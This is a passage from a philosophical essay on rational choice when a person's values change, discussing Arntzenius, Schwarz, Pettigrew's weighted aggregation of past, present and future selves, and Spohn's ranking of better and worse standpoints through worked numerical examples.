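On the evidential theory, taking only A is strong evidence that A is full, so that choice scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Taking both is evidence that A is empty, so that choice scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, and on this theory Mary should take only A. On the causal theory, her choice can't change what is already in the box. If q is her credence that A is full, taking only A scores 10q and taking both scores 10q + 1, so she should take both whatever q is.

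Arntzenius then adds a delay. Mary types her choice into a computer, and she sees what is in the boxes before anyone opens them for her. By then she isn't sure what she typed, so she can still have a view about which choice it would be better to have made. In the table, q is 0.5, on the assumption that she at first thought herself equally likely to make either choice.

| | Only A | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
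| Before looking, evidential theory | 9 | 2 |
| Before looking, causal theory | 5 | 6 |
| After seeing that A is empty, either theory | 0 | 1 |
| After seeing that A is full, either theory | 10 | 11 |
| Average of the two later scores | 5 | 6 |

If Mary follows the evidential theory, she prefers taking only A, although she knows that whatever she sees will make her prefer having taken both. Only new evidence changes her mind, so she violates Weak Desire Reflection. If she follows the causal theory, her present scores equal the averages.

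The difference comes from the credences that each theory uses. If a person satisfies van Fraassen's principle, her present credence that A is full equals the average of her possible later ones. The causal scores depend only on that credence, so the present scores also equal the average of the later ones. The evidential scores depend on the credence that A is full *given each choice*, and a conditional credence need not equal the average of its possible later values. Before looking, Mary's credence that A is full given that she takes only A is 0.9. After she looks, it will be either 0 or 1, which she now considers equally likely, so the average is 0.5.

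### Deriving the desire principle from the belief principle

It would be odd if evidential theorists could satisfy van Fraassen's principle and still violate its counterpart for desire. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, argues that Arntzenius chose the wrong counterpart. Schwarz's version copies the conditional form of van Fraassen's principle:

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

Here D₁(A | B) is the present desirability of A and B together. Schwarz argues that this version follows from belief reflection if the person knows that their desires will change only in rational response to evidence. His proof is roughly as follows.

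1. List everything the person might learn before the later time, and pick out the items given which A now has desirability x. Let E be the claim that at least one of these items is true.
2. Suppose the later desirability of A will be x. Then the person will have learned one of these items, and so will be certain of E.
3. By belief reflection, on that supposition they should be certain of E now.
4. Given E, the desirability of A is x.
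5. So on the supposition that its later desirability is x, A already has desirability x.

Mary satisfies this version even if she follows the evidential theory. If she will later score "only A" at 10, then A is full, and taking only A when it is full is worth 10. She violates Arntzenius's version because it averages her later scores using her overall credence that A is full, which is 0.5, while her evidential score of 9 uses the probabilities given that she takes only A, which are 0.9 that A is full and 0.1 that it is empty.

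Schwarz also thinks that rational people can violate the averaging version, and gives a lottery as an example. Mary can buy a ticket for 1 dollar that has a 50 per cent chance of winning 1,000 dollars. If she doesn't buy it, an administrative error still gives her a one in ten thousand chance of the prize. She should obviously buy. Later she learns whether she won, but has forgotten whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, since she would then be 1 dollar better off. She could foresee this, but buying was still right.

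This weakens Arntzenius's argument, but I don't think it refutes the argument. Mary's later hope is about which news of her past action would be most welcome. If she learns that she won and asks instead what her choice caused, she should be glad of the ticket she probably bought, because without it she would almost certainly have won nothing. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, later drew a similar distinction between an act's value as news and its choiceworthiness. He finds it plausible that if one option is more choiceworthy than another given every possible answer to some question, it is more choiceworthy now. That favours taking both boxes, but evidential theorists can reply that choiceworthiness is the same thing as value as news.

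Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, offers a counterexample to the revised principle. Before a battle, a soldier can spend some money on armour or on drink, and should clearly buy armour. Ahmed thinks that once a time-traveller reveals whether the soldier will survive, armour is a waste of money either way, since it is useless to someone who will die and unnecessary for someone who will live. Schwarz disagrees, because a soldier who knows they will die, and is going without armour, should think armour would probably have saved them, and so can't be content with that decision. He suspects that people will divide over this case as they do over Newcomb's problem, in which case neither side can use it to persuade the other.

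### Why new values fall outside the principle

The second step of Schwarz's proof is the important one for a foreseen change of values. It uses the person's *present* desirabilities to calculate how the later self will score A after learning each item, which works only if the later self combines the new information with the same basic utilities. Schwarz excludes changes caused by a knock on the head, and an intrinsic value change makes this step fail in the same way, even if nothing about it is irrational. Arntzenius's friend likewise has the same utilities as the person taking the advice.

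In the job example, the present self scores taking the job at 4 and staying at 6, and the self who took the job would score it at 9. Suppose we drop the assumption of certainty for now and treat the 4 as an average. By present values, the job is worth 7 if the team is friendly and 1 if it is not, and each is equally likely. A friend with the same values who had met the team would score the job at 7 or 1. The person should take the job if the friend's score is 7 and stay if it is 1. The friend's possible scores average 4, as Weak Desire Reflection requires.

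When a person scores an option by its effects and their basic utilities stay fixed, possible good news about the option has to balance possible bad news, so they cannot expect learning more to raise its score. (Models of refining one's values use a similar condition of no expected gain.) A rise from 4 to 9 that is foreseen with certainty must therefore come at least partly from new values. If the later self also knows more about the team, the present self should use that knowledge but combine it with present utilities. The rule is then still non-reflective.

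Applying the unrestricted principle instead leads to a strange result, because a person's later values depend on what they choose. Suppose all the scores share a common scale. For the two open cells, suppose the self who took the job scores staying at 5, and the self who stayed keeps today's score of 4 for the job. If q is the person's credence that they will take the job, the expected later scores are 4 + 5q for the job and 6 − q for staying. The job scores higher whenever q is above ⅓, so the principle would require people to want the job merely because they thought they had a better than one in three chance of taking it.

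None of this shows that the new values are worse. The person may have some other reason to think the later self is a better judge of what to want, but they can't conclude this from the fact that it comes later or is better informed.

### If values were opinions

A reflection principle could extend to basic values if having a value meant believing something. Pettigrew considers a view he calls objectivism, on which there is one true utility function and a person's utilities are their best estimates of it. On this view, a change of values would be a change of belief, so van Fraassen's principle would apply to it.

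Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and indifferent about joining the army. She thinks it equally likely that the objective utility of life as a soldier is 9 and that it is 1, so her own utility for it is 5. She expects that by 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one figure or the other. Her utility will then be either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She now thinks these equally likely, so her expected later utility is 5, the same as her present one. Pettigrew proves that for people like Effie, present evaluations of options equal the expected later ones, so it makes no difference which they use. The proof assumes that they satisfy van Fraassen's principle and that, supposing they perform a given act, they treat the state of the world as independent of which utility function is the true one.

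Unlike Effie, people who foresee a change in their values often know which way their values will move. Fernando can bind himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity when he retires. He wants to, but knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. An objectivist could say that his credences about value will drift irrationally, as they might under a drug, and that he should disregard the later ones. The objectivist can't say this about his partner Franklin, who expects to move from favouring health charities to favouring educational ones and considers both views reasonable. Franklin's case is like the stock market example. Pettigrew's objectivist would have him treat his later view as evidence about which charity is better, give it whatever weight it deserves, and choose by his updated present credences, which needn't match the later view.

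Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many facts about value. He grants that most people think it objectively worse for the world to end than for someone to scratch a finger. But objectivism also requires a fact about whether self-direction is better than conformity, and exactly how much better. One could accept objectivism for some values only. It fits convictions, such as those of Parfit's young man, better than it fits a person's liking for whatever kind of work they happen to be doing.

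Pettigrew thinks updating on other selves' views is not enough where values are not opinions. He compares a person with someone who decides for a group. If the members share the same utilities but have different beliefs, the decider can learn from everyone's beliefs and then act on their own updated beliefs. Nobody can complain, because they were all trying to find the truth. If the members have different utilities, a decider who uses only their own has ignored what the others care about. Pettigrew thinks past and future selves could complain of being ignored in the same way. Someone who judges by present values alone can reply that a person's selves are not a group whose members have claims on one another.

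## Adding up past, present and future values

Pettigrew's own theory assumes that a person's selves do have claims on one another. He treats a person as a group of selves, each with the values the person holds at one time, and the present self as the member whose turn it is to decide. In a 2021 blog post, he says that the present self received its power to decide from an earlier self and will soon pass it on. In his book, he compares this to a group of captives who take turns holding the power to decide. He thinks whoever holds it must take the others' preferences into account, even if the others have done nothing to earn this.

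### The rule

To turn this into a decision rule, Pettigrew replaces the single utility function in the standard formula with a weighted average:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s ‖ a) × [αₛ,₁ × Uₛ,₁(a & s) + … + αₛ,ₙ × Uₛ,ₙ(a & s)]

Each state s now includes a history of the person's values. Uₛ,₁ to Uₛ,ₙ are the utility functions of the person's successive selves in that state, and the αs are weights from 0 to 1 that add up to 1. P still stands for the person's present credences. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution.

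Each self scores the whole history, including the parts it does not live through. The would-be novelist in the first section will lose interest in the book once it is finished, but the scores of the selves who wanted to have written one still count in favour of writing it.

In the job example, the result depends on the weights:

| Weights of past, present and future selves | Taking the job | Staying |
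|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 6.5 | 6 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 4.67 | 6.67 |

The first row is the non-reflective rule, a special case of the formula. If the present self has weight w and the future self has the rest, taking the job scores 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w, which exceeds 6 only if w is below 0.6. The past self prefers staying so strongly that it can change the result with very little weight. If the present and future selves share the remaining weight equally, staying wins once the past self's weight exceeds 1/15.

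### Values about values

Pettigrew reaches this rule after rejecting three others. He thinks the first, on which people only want to get whatever they value at the time, makes it too easy to change one's values. He thinks the second, objectivism, requires too many facts about value. The third, which he finds in work by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, is that people should go by the values they would like to have.

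His example is Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in frivolity, but would like to be a little more like his friend Gail, who enjoys both. Giang's *higher-order* utilities, which he assigns to having particular values, favour changing his ordinary ones. Pettigrew agrees that this proposal suits Giang, who should spend more time with Gail.

He objects to making it the general rule because higher-order utilities often change along with the ordinary ones. Someone may now approve of preferring a child-free life but, as a parent, would approve of preferring parenthood. The choice between present and future values then arises again for the higher-order utilities, and appealing to a third level starts a regress.

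He also sees no reason why the higher level should win a conflict. Someone who believes that it is colder than 15°C and denies that it is colder than 30°C has to change one of these opinions, but consistency doesn't determine which. Giang could likewise restore harmony by no longer wishing to be different. In a review of the book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that readers may think higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get. This second objection does seem too hasty. It works against a mere wish to have other desires, as Watson's objection to Frankfurt did, but judging that frivolity is worth valuing involves more than wishing to value it.

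### Averaging values but not beliefs

There are two reasons to average the selves' utilities instead of combining their preference rankings directly. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individuals' rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one individual total control, and rank any two options solely by how the individuals rank those two. Pettigrew is more concerned that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another.

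A second possibility is to average the selves' expected utilities. Pettigrew objects that people can favour the same option for conflicting reasons, and that a good method need not preserve such superficial agreement. One of his examples shows how this agreement can arise, although he uses it to illustrate a different problem, described below. Two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* without knowing if it is a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Staying at home is worth 0 to both.

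| | Biopic | Political drama |
|---|---|---|
| Maura's utility | 3 | −5 |
| Noni's utility | −5 | 3 |
| Average utility | −1 | −1 |

Maura is 75 per cent confident that the film is a biopic, and Noni is 75 per cent confident that it is a drama. Each therefore gives the film an expected utility of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 and wants to go. But their average utility will be (3 − 5)/2 = −1 whichever kind of film it is. They both want to go only because they disagree about which kind it is. Pettigrew combines utilities before bringing in credences, so this kind of agreement does not settle what they should choose together.

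The selves' credences do not need averaging. A person's present credences should already take account of what past selves knew and of anything the person can infer from what later selves will think, as explained in the previous section. Averaging the selves' expected utilities would bring back out-of-date beliefs, because each past self's expected utilities depend on that self's credences.

This method's recommendation can depend on how finely the outcomes are described, a problem that the philosopher Matthias Hild pointed out for groups and that the film example was meant to illustrate. If Maura and Noni treat "seeing *Washington*" as one outcome without asking what kind of film it is, each gives it a utility of 1, so the average is 1 and they should go. Pettigrew shows that the same thing can happen within one life. In his example, a prospective parent's liking for an introverted or extroverted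 child will shift as they learn which the child is. Not adopting scores 1, while adopting scores 2 if the outcomes are described coarsely and 0 if they are described more finely.

His solution is to describe outcomes finely enough to settle everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Further detail then changes none of these selves' utilities. That much detail is a lot to ask of someone facing a change of values, because they have to list things they don't care about yet.

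### What the argument for averaging shows

Pettigrew supports weighted averages with a principle he calls minimal mutilation, under which a compromise should be no further from the group members' views than it has to be. Suppose three people score going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. A group score of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts is a poor compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to everyone's scores.

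If we plot each person's two scores as a point on a graph, the three points form a triangle, and the weighted averages are the points inside it and on its edges. From any point outside the triangle, we can move to a point in it that is closer to all three people's points, but any move from a point in the triangle takes us further from at least one of them. The argument needs a measure of distance, and he derives the ordinary straight-line measure from more basic conditions.

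But the triangle includes its corners, and at each corner one member has all the weight, so the argument can't exclude a rule that gives all the weight to the present self. Pettigrew objects that this rule would never let people escape their present values unless doing so served those values. In the blog post, Pettigrew says that people have something like a moral duty to give their future selves some weight. The mathematics shows how to combine the selves' values if they all have a claim to some weight, but whether they do is closer to a question of fairness.

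### Comparing utilities between selves

As the first section showed, rescaling the new self's utilities can reverse the result in the job example. Adding or subtracting a constant can reverse it too. In a committee with a fixed membership, subtracting 2 from all of one member's utilities would lower every option's average by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the self who enjoys the new job exists only if the person takes it, so subtracting 2 from that self's utilities lowers only the score for taking the job. The new self's utility for the job falls from 9 to 7, and with equal weights for present and future, taking the job scores 5.5, less than staying. Pettigrew therefore has to fix both the unit and the zero of each self's scale.

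He rejects several existing methods:

- **Imagining oneself in each position.** The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. For selves, this might mean comparing losing one's job now with being a parent whose child has lost theirs. It is doubtful that someone who has never been a parent can do this accurately.
- **Giving everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1.** Someone who dreamt up a new and more horrible form of torture would then raise the utility they assign to a lemon ice cream.
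- **Finding two outcomes that both selves value equally.** After becoming a police officer, Aneri might say that she values chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as before. But a full description of an outcome also includes her career, which she now values differently. Only the difference between having chocolate and having vanilla has stayed the same, and this fixes the unit but not the zero.

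Pettigrew's own method compares a change in how much someone values an outcome with the gap in value between two outcomes. In the job example, the present self prefers staying by 2 units and gives the new job a score of 4. If the person can judge that their liking for life in the new job would rise by two and a half times that gap, the rise is 5 units and the future self's score is 9. Two such judgements are enough to fix a self's whole scale.

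He thinks people can reasonably make these judgements, because they don't need to know the absolute strength of any desire. But the method relies on comparing how much someone values a thing at two different times, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense. Memory may help a person who has already changed, but someone still deciding has to rely on what others say about similar changes. The judgements also have to be fairly precise. With equal weights for present and future, taking the job comes out ahead only if the new self would score it above 8, so the person's liking for it would have to rise by more than twice the original gap.

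### Selves who exist only if one option is chosen

In Pettigrew's formula, only the selves who exist in a given history score that history. The two open cells in the job table therefore do not need to be filled in, and the same is true on Bykvist's view of prudence.

This gives a clear answer in one of his harder cases. Cheragh wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. Suppose she now scores writing at 7 and not writing at 5, and that after writing the novel she would score that life at 4. With equal weights for present and future, writing scores 5.5 and not writing scores 5, so she should write it. The score her later self would give to the life without the novel doesn't count, however high it is.

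The formula also counts the satisfaction of possible selves as a reason to bring them into existence, which is harder to defend. Pettigrew says that people owe their future selves consideration because present decisions affect those selves. This is a good reason to consider how the new self would fare if the person took the job. But if the person stays, that self never exists and has no complaint, so Pettigrew's reason does not by itself explain why its score of 9 should count in favour of creating it.

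### What a person owes to past selves

Pettigrew accepts few constraints on the weights, and says these are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. One of them concerns the weight of past selves. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago, which in this framework means past selves should always have a weight of 0.

Brandt credited Parfit and James Griffin with an apparent counterexample to the view that past values count for nothing. Bill has been an atheist all his adult life and has always valued facing death without the comfort of religion. Now that he is dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. On this view, it seems that he should send for one, which many people find hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill could ignore his new desire because it is not "ideal". But then none of Bill's values would have any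 weight, so he could do anything he liked.

Pettigrew thinks Bill still holds his atheist values and fear is tempting him to act against them. If so, Bill can decide not to call the priest on the basis of his present values alone. Pettigrew contrasts him with Brenda, who converts after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* in the Vatican and is fatally injured in a car accident on the way home. Her values really have changed, and it seems fine for her to ask for a priest. Neither case shows that past values count.

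Pettigrew bases his own case for counting past values on debts. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her, and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni leans slightly against going. She could reasonably let her grandmother's wish decide the matter, even though her grandmother is now dead. Pettigrew sees a parallel in Blandine, who for years wanted to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise and to study, so that she could support herself while making music. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music, and now she wants to use her place at university to study physics. According to Pettigrew's *Beneficiary Principle*, a present self who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by past selves must give some weight to those selves' preferences.

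One might object that Blandine abandoned her values, whereas the grandmother never did. He replies that none of Blandine's past selves changed its mind, because each kept its values for as long as it existed. That reply will convince only people who already think of a person as a group of selves.

The principle has little content until someone specifies how much weight a given sacrifice earns. Pettigrew suggests that a larger sacrifice earns more weight and creates a stronger obligation, and that the obligation is also stronger if the recipient sought the benefit than if they could not refuse it. He has to exclude favours done to put others in one's debt. He calls these favours investments, because a person who makes a sacrifice neither expects compensation nor would receive any if their intentions succeeded.

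This excludes many of the cases the principle seemed to cover. Pettigrew accepts that Roshni's grandmother made no sacrifice if she taught Roshni to get her to university. By the same test, Blandine's past selves made no sacrifice if they practised so that she would become a musician. They made a sacrifice only if they were trying to give her a free choice, and then they have less reason to complain about what she chooses. In the job example, the past self's scores of 1 and 8 would count on this basis only if that self had made such a sacrifice.

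### Extra weight for nearer selves

When all selves get equal weight, the result depends on how we count them. The job example had one past, one present and one future self, and staying won by 6.67 to 4.67. Suppose we count one self per year, giving ten past selves, one present self and thirty future ones, and the selves in each period score the options as before. Taking the job then scores (10 × 1 + 4 + 30 × 9) / 41 = 6.93 and staying scores 6.49, so taking the job wins.

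Pettigrew also objects that requiring equal weights could make a person feel alienated from their own decisions. The person may share few memories, beliefs or values with their self of fifty years from now, yet that self would have as much say as the present one. Pettigrew borrows the point about alienation from Peter Railton's discussion of utilitarianism.

Another objection, which he calls the Stoic objection, is that with equal weights the rule would often require people to acquire whatever values their circumstances will best satisfy. Research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and her colleagues indicates that police training itself changes trainees' values, so people can partly choose what they will value by choosing a career.

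Pettigrew recommends considering how closely connected the selves are, an idea he takes from Parfit. People may give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. In the job example, the self who took the job would share fewer values with the present self than the self who stayed would. If the self who took the job gets a weight of 0.3 and the self who stayed gets 0.5, with the rest going to the present self, taking the job scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, while the score for staying is still 6.

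### Fixed and shifting weights

Weights based on nearness to the time of choice change over time, because a future self who is distant today will eventually be the present self. Whether a rule's weights change greatly affects how the rule behaves.

Suppose first that they don't. Let h be a complete history, including the person's values at every time, and let self i have the weight α(h, i) whichever self is choosing. Define

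W(h) = Σᵢ α(h, i) × Uᵢ(h)

W does not depend on the date of the choice, so every self calculates the same W. Each self maximises the expected value of W using its own credences. This is the standard theory with one unchanging utility function over whole lives. If the person learns by conditionalisation, a plan that is best at the start remains best as they carry it out, however much their values change. Pettigrew likewise notes that with fixed weights a person's decision-making preferences never switch.

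A reflective rule with fixed weights therefore leads to the same choices as a non-reflective rule for someone whose present utility function is W. The two rules differ in why the person makes those choices, so the theory needs Pettigrew's realism about utilities. If a utility function merely summarised a person's choices, nothing would distinguish the two rules.

Now suppose that whichever self is choosing gets a weight of 0.7, and the other self gets 0.3. Suppose also that the person in the job example can take the job for a year and then go back.

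| History | Present self | Later self | Average at the start | Average a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6 | 6 | 6 | – |
| Take the job and keep it | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Take the job for a year, then go back | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 5.9 |

At the start, the best plan is to take the job for a year. But after the year, the later self has the larger weight, and keeping the job scores highest. A naive chooser would end up with the history that scored lowest at the start. A sophisticated chooser would foresee this and either turn the job down or ensure that they leave after a year. If the weights had remained 0.7 for the earlier self and 0.3 for the later one, the person would have gone back as planned.

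Exponential discounting, which solved Strotz's problem, is less help here. It keeps the relative weights of any two future selves constant, but the relative weights of past selves must stay constant too. Someone who gives each year's self 10 per cent less weight than the previous year's would have to give the self of ten years ago 2.9 times the weight of the present one. Strotz could ignore the past because in his model past consumption does not affect the value of later consumption, but a past self may care about what the person does now.

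### Whether shifting weights are irrational

Arif Ahmed has objected to Parfit's idea on similar grounds. As Pettigrew explains the objection, people lose much of their short-term memory within an hour, so they are much less connected to their self an hour from now than to their self a minute from now. But they are almost as connected to their self a year and an hour from now as to their self a year and a minute from now. Weights based on connection therefore do not fall at a constant rate. If the same pattern holds at every date, the person's preferences will switch as time passes, and others can exploit this.

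Arntzenius's merchant used the same method. In Pettigrew's version, a person pays in the morning for a ticket to *Hamilton* instead of taking a free one to *In the Heights*, then pays again in the afternoon to swap the *Hamilton* ticket for the *In the Heights* one.

Pettigrew first denies that the pattern of weights has to be the same at every date. A person may be more connected to tomorrow's self on the day their first child is born than on an ordinary day. But he accepts that many stretches of life are uniform enough for Ahmed's argument to apply, so people who use such weights will often be open to exploitation.

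He denies that this makes them irrational. Someone who preferred *In the Heights* all day would avoid paying twice. But if the morning's choice were final, that person would pick the musical that the actual morning self likes less. No alternative set of preferences does better in every situation by both morning and afternoon standards. This is a good reply to the claim that changing preferences are irrational in themselves, but it doesn't help people who foresee a switch choose between the naive, sophisticated and resolute approaches.

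### Later selves with worse or better values

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022), Susanne Burri argues that the theory offers limited practical guidance because it leaves the weights so open. She discusses the example of Fernando's pension from the previous section. In the published book, Fernando expects that by retirement he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, but the formula can support either choice, depending on the weights. Giving extra weight to nearer selves does favour binding himself, since his present self is the nearest.

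Burri then reverses the case. Fernanda would like to spend the money on portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit now to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say Fernanda's later values are morally better and so deserve more weight. The theory can allow this, because Pettigrew never claimed that his list of considerations was complete. But if people can keep adding considerations, they get little guidance from the formula itself. Burri recommends the book anyway, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

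The same freedom to choose weights lets the theory deal with vicious future selves. Suppose the new job were in a criminal gang, and the later self scored it at 9 because they had come to enjoy cruelty. With equal weights for present and future, the person should join. If cruel values get no weight, only the present self's scores count, 4 for joining and 6 for not joining, so the person should stay away.

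Someone still has to decide which values to exclude. If the present self decides by its own moral views, a person who is cruel now could exclude a kinder later self's values as weak. Giving extra weight to selves with similar values would make this worse. Pettigrew could appeal instead to moral facts that do not depend on what any of the selves think. His objection to objectivism was that it needs too many such facts, so he could accept a few, including one about cruelty. But these few facts would not help with most changes of value, such as Aneri's, in which neither the old values nor the new ones are vicious.

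## Ranking future standpoints as better or worse judges

Pettigrew's formula needs a weight for every self, and he leaves most of the weights to the person choosing. In *Strategic Rationality* (1999), Spohn instead has the agent rank standpoints by how good they are for judging options. If one standpoint is neither *superior* nor *inferior* to another, the two are incomparable. People think themselves better placed to judge after they learn something and worse placed after they forget it. Spohn extends this to values. An education in wine might improve someone's standpoint, and brainwashing would make it worse.

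Spohn treats the ranking of standpoints as a third ingredient of the agent's psychology, alongside credences and utilities, and does not define superiority in terms of anything else. He requires only that no standpoint be superior to itself, and that if A is superior to B and B to C, then A is superior to C. The ranking is personal, so two people can rank the same change differently and both comply with the theory.

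### The dinner party

Friends in the country have invited Spohn to dinner. There is no public transport, so he must drive or take a cab, and he knows he will be drunk by the end of the evening. If he drives there, he will have to decide late at night how to get home, and by then driving will seem safe to him.

| Plan | Sober self | Drunk self |
|---|---|---|
| Cab both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
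| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

While sober, he would most like to drive there and take a cab home. But he can't expect to carry out this plan, because he will prefer to drive home once he is drunk. Spohn's *consistency constraint* excludes the plan because, as in sophisticated choice, it allows only plans whose later steps the later self will consider best when the time comes. The remaining options are to take a cab both ways or drive both ways.

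The constraint does not determine which standpoint to use when comparing these two plans. The drunk self prefers driving (−5) to the cab (−40), and the sober self prefers the cab (−40) to driving (−50). Spohn thinks the agent should obviously use the sober figures and order the cab. Yet if the agent expected to learn something during the evening, such as that the road home was closed, he should plan to rely on his later self's assessment. A general rule therefore has to specify when to trust the later standpoint.

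### The positive counterpart

Spohn calls a change *favourable* if it leads to a superior standpoint and *unfavourable* if it leads to an inferior one. The *positive counterpart* of a later standpoint is the one the agent would have reached by undergoing the favourable changes open to it and none of the unfavourable ones. The positive counterpart of the drunk self is the sober self. A self who has learned something is its own positive counterpart. If the agent could have learned something but chose not to, the positive counterpart is the better-informed standpoint it would have reached.

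The agent may never occupy the positive counterpart. For example, wine might make Spohn both better company and reckless. He would then judge the evening from a standpoint that was both relaxed and careful, even though he would never be both at once. The agent must still be able to reach this standpoint, because otherwise agents would have to judge everything from the standpoint of some unattainable moral ideal.

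It is easy enough to separate good changes from bad ones in someone's taste in wine, but it may be harder with basic values. Suppose parenthood makes someone more patient and less interested in the wider world, and both changes come from absorption in the child. It is then unclear what that person would value, or how strongly, if they had gained only the patience.

Under the *principle of reevaluation*, the agent scores what it will do at each later standpoint by that standpoint's positive counterpart. If it could have reached any of several superior standpoints, as when a test has several possible results, it averages their scores, weighted by the probability of reaching each. In the notation used earlier, the rule is

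V(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ × EUᵢ⁺(sᵢ)

Here i indexes the standpoints that act a might lead to, and pᵢ is the probability of reaching standpoint i. The term sᵢ is what the agent will do there, which the consistency constraint requires to be best as judged from standpoint i. EUᵢ⁺(sᵢ) is the expected utility of doing sᵢ according to the positive counterpart of i. The agent uses the later standpoint to predict what it will do, and the positive counterpart to judge how good that would be. For a longer series of choices, the agent works backwards from the last one.

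At the dinner party, ordering a cab scores −40. If Spohn drives there, he will also drive home, which scores −50 from the sober standpoint.

When an agent expects only to learn, the rule agrees with standard decision theory. If the agent turns down free information, it judges the result by the average of the informed standpoints it could have reached. By van Fraassen's principle, that average is the same as its present standpoint, so free information never makes an option worse. The rule also explains why people write things down before they forget them.

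### Favourable, unfavourable and incomparable values

In the job example, the result depends on how the chooser ranks the new values. The table shows whose scores the rule uses. The 5 is an assumption about how the self who took the job would score staying, which the example left open.

| New values ranked as | Taking the job | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior | 4 (present self) | 6 (present self) |
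| Superior | 9 (self who took the job) | 5 (self who took the job) |
| Incomparable | 9 (self who took the job) | 6 (self who stayed) |

If the chooser ranks the new values as inferior, the rule gives the same answer as judging by present values alone. Spohn reads Strotz's consistent planning as the special case in which every foreseen change is unfavourable.

If the new values are superior, the chooser judges both lives by them, including the life in which they never acquire those values. Spohn concludes that people should make a favourable change as likely as they can. This is right when the change leaves their options the same, because a better judge will choose at least as well among those options. But taking a job changes a person's life as well as their values. If the self who took the job scored staying at 10 instead of 5, the rule would recommend staying, even though the change of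 values was favourable.

Cheragh, Pettigrew's would-be novelist, is in this position if she regards higher literary standards as superior. By those standards her novel would score 4. Suppose that life without it would score 8. Spohn's rule then implies that she should not write it, whereas Pettigrew's formula, which left out the 8, implied that she should.

The rule can also recommend developing a strong attachment. Spohn notes that most models of addiction treat the addicted state as inferior, but that the economist Roger McCain also described positive addictions, such as to classical music and good wine. Suppose the potential addict's figures applied to someone who might become absorbed in opera. This person should start if the opera lover's standpoint is superior, because that standpoint favours getting hooked by 8 to 1, but not if it is inferior, because their present values favour never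 starting by 5 to 0.

Spohn's main examples of incomparable values are those that come with ageing and maturing. When values are incomparable, each later self scores its own life, and the agent chooses the life with the higher score. Pettigrew objected to this comparison as a general rule because it would make changing one's values far too easy. Spohn limits it to changes that the agent ranks as neither better nor worse. For those changes, however, the present self's preference for staying the same has no weight. If Aneri, who was choosing between police and conservation work, thought the two sets of values incomparable, she would have to join the police for a very slightly better fit.

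This comparison also needs a common scale for the two selves, which Spohn assumes but doesn't defend. The verdicts in the table's first two rows don't depend on such a scale.

### No trade-offs between better and worse judges

An inferior self's approval of its life adds nothing to the score, however strong that approval is. Spohn wanted this result, and he asks why, if he could choose, he should not become a "lucky idiot" instead of an intellectual full of doubts. If superiority only added a bonus to a standpoint's utility, enough happiness would outweigh the bonus, and he thinks that would be wrong.

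Ranking standpoints also helps with the pill that makes people glad they took it, because someone who ranks the pill-taker's standpoint as inferior can ignore the pill-taker's approval, however intense.

But a small difference in the ranking can have a large effect. In the job example, a chooser scores the job at 4 if they think the new values slightly worse than the old ones, and at 9 if they think them merely different. Superiority has no degrees in Spohn's theory, so no score between these is possible. People facing a real change of values are often unsure whether it would be for the better, but the formula does not include credences about the ranking.

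### Two stories for one tree

In 2009 Spohn argued that decision theory needs some such ranking. He was criticizing the tree of local decision models described in the first section, which he calls a *global decision model*. He gives pairs of stories that have the same tree but seem to require different choices. If he is right, no rule that uses only the information in the tree can be correct.

In one story, a man has a serious disease with probability 0.5. A treatment works well for people with the disease but has unpleasant side effects for those without it. A doctor offers him a test at negligible cost. The test has a 0.25 chance of confirming the disease, a 0.25 chance of ruling it out, and a 0.5 chance of giving no information.

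In the companion story his train leaves tomorrow at either 8 or 11, with equal probability, and he can't find out which. If he goes early he may have to wait three hours, and if he goes late he may miss it. He can write both times down tonight. If he doesn't, he has a 0.5 chance of remembering both. Otherwise he will forget one of them, each equally likely, and be certain that the train leaves at the other.

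The payoffs are the same in both stories.

| | Disease, or early train | No disease, or late train |
|---|---|---|
| Have the treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Skip the treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

Without further information, having the treatment or going early has an expected utility of 0, and the alternative has an expected utility of −4. Spohn thinks the agent should obviously take the test, which lets his credences change, and write the times down, which prevents them from changing.

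The stories share a tree only because of an odd assumption about forgetting. In Spohn's tree, the probability of becoming certain of the late train when the train is early is 0. So he would only forget the wrong time, and his certainty in the morning would be as reliable as the medical test. If his memory worked like that, he should not write the times down. Spohn concedes that forgetting does not usually work this way but says that it does in his story.

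With ordinary forgetting, the time he forgets has nothing to do with when the train leaves. The averages then differ.

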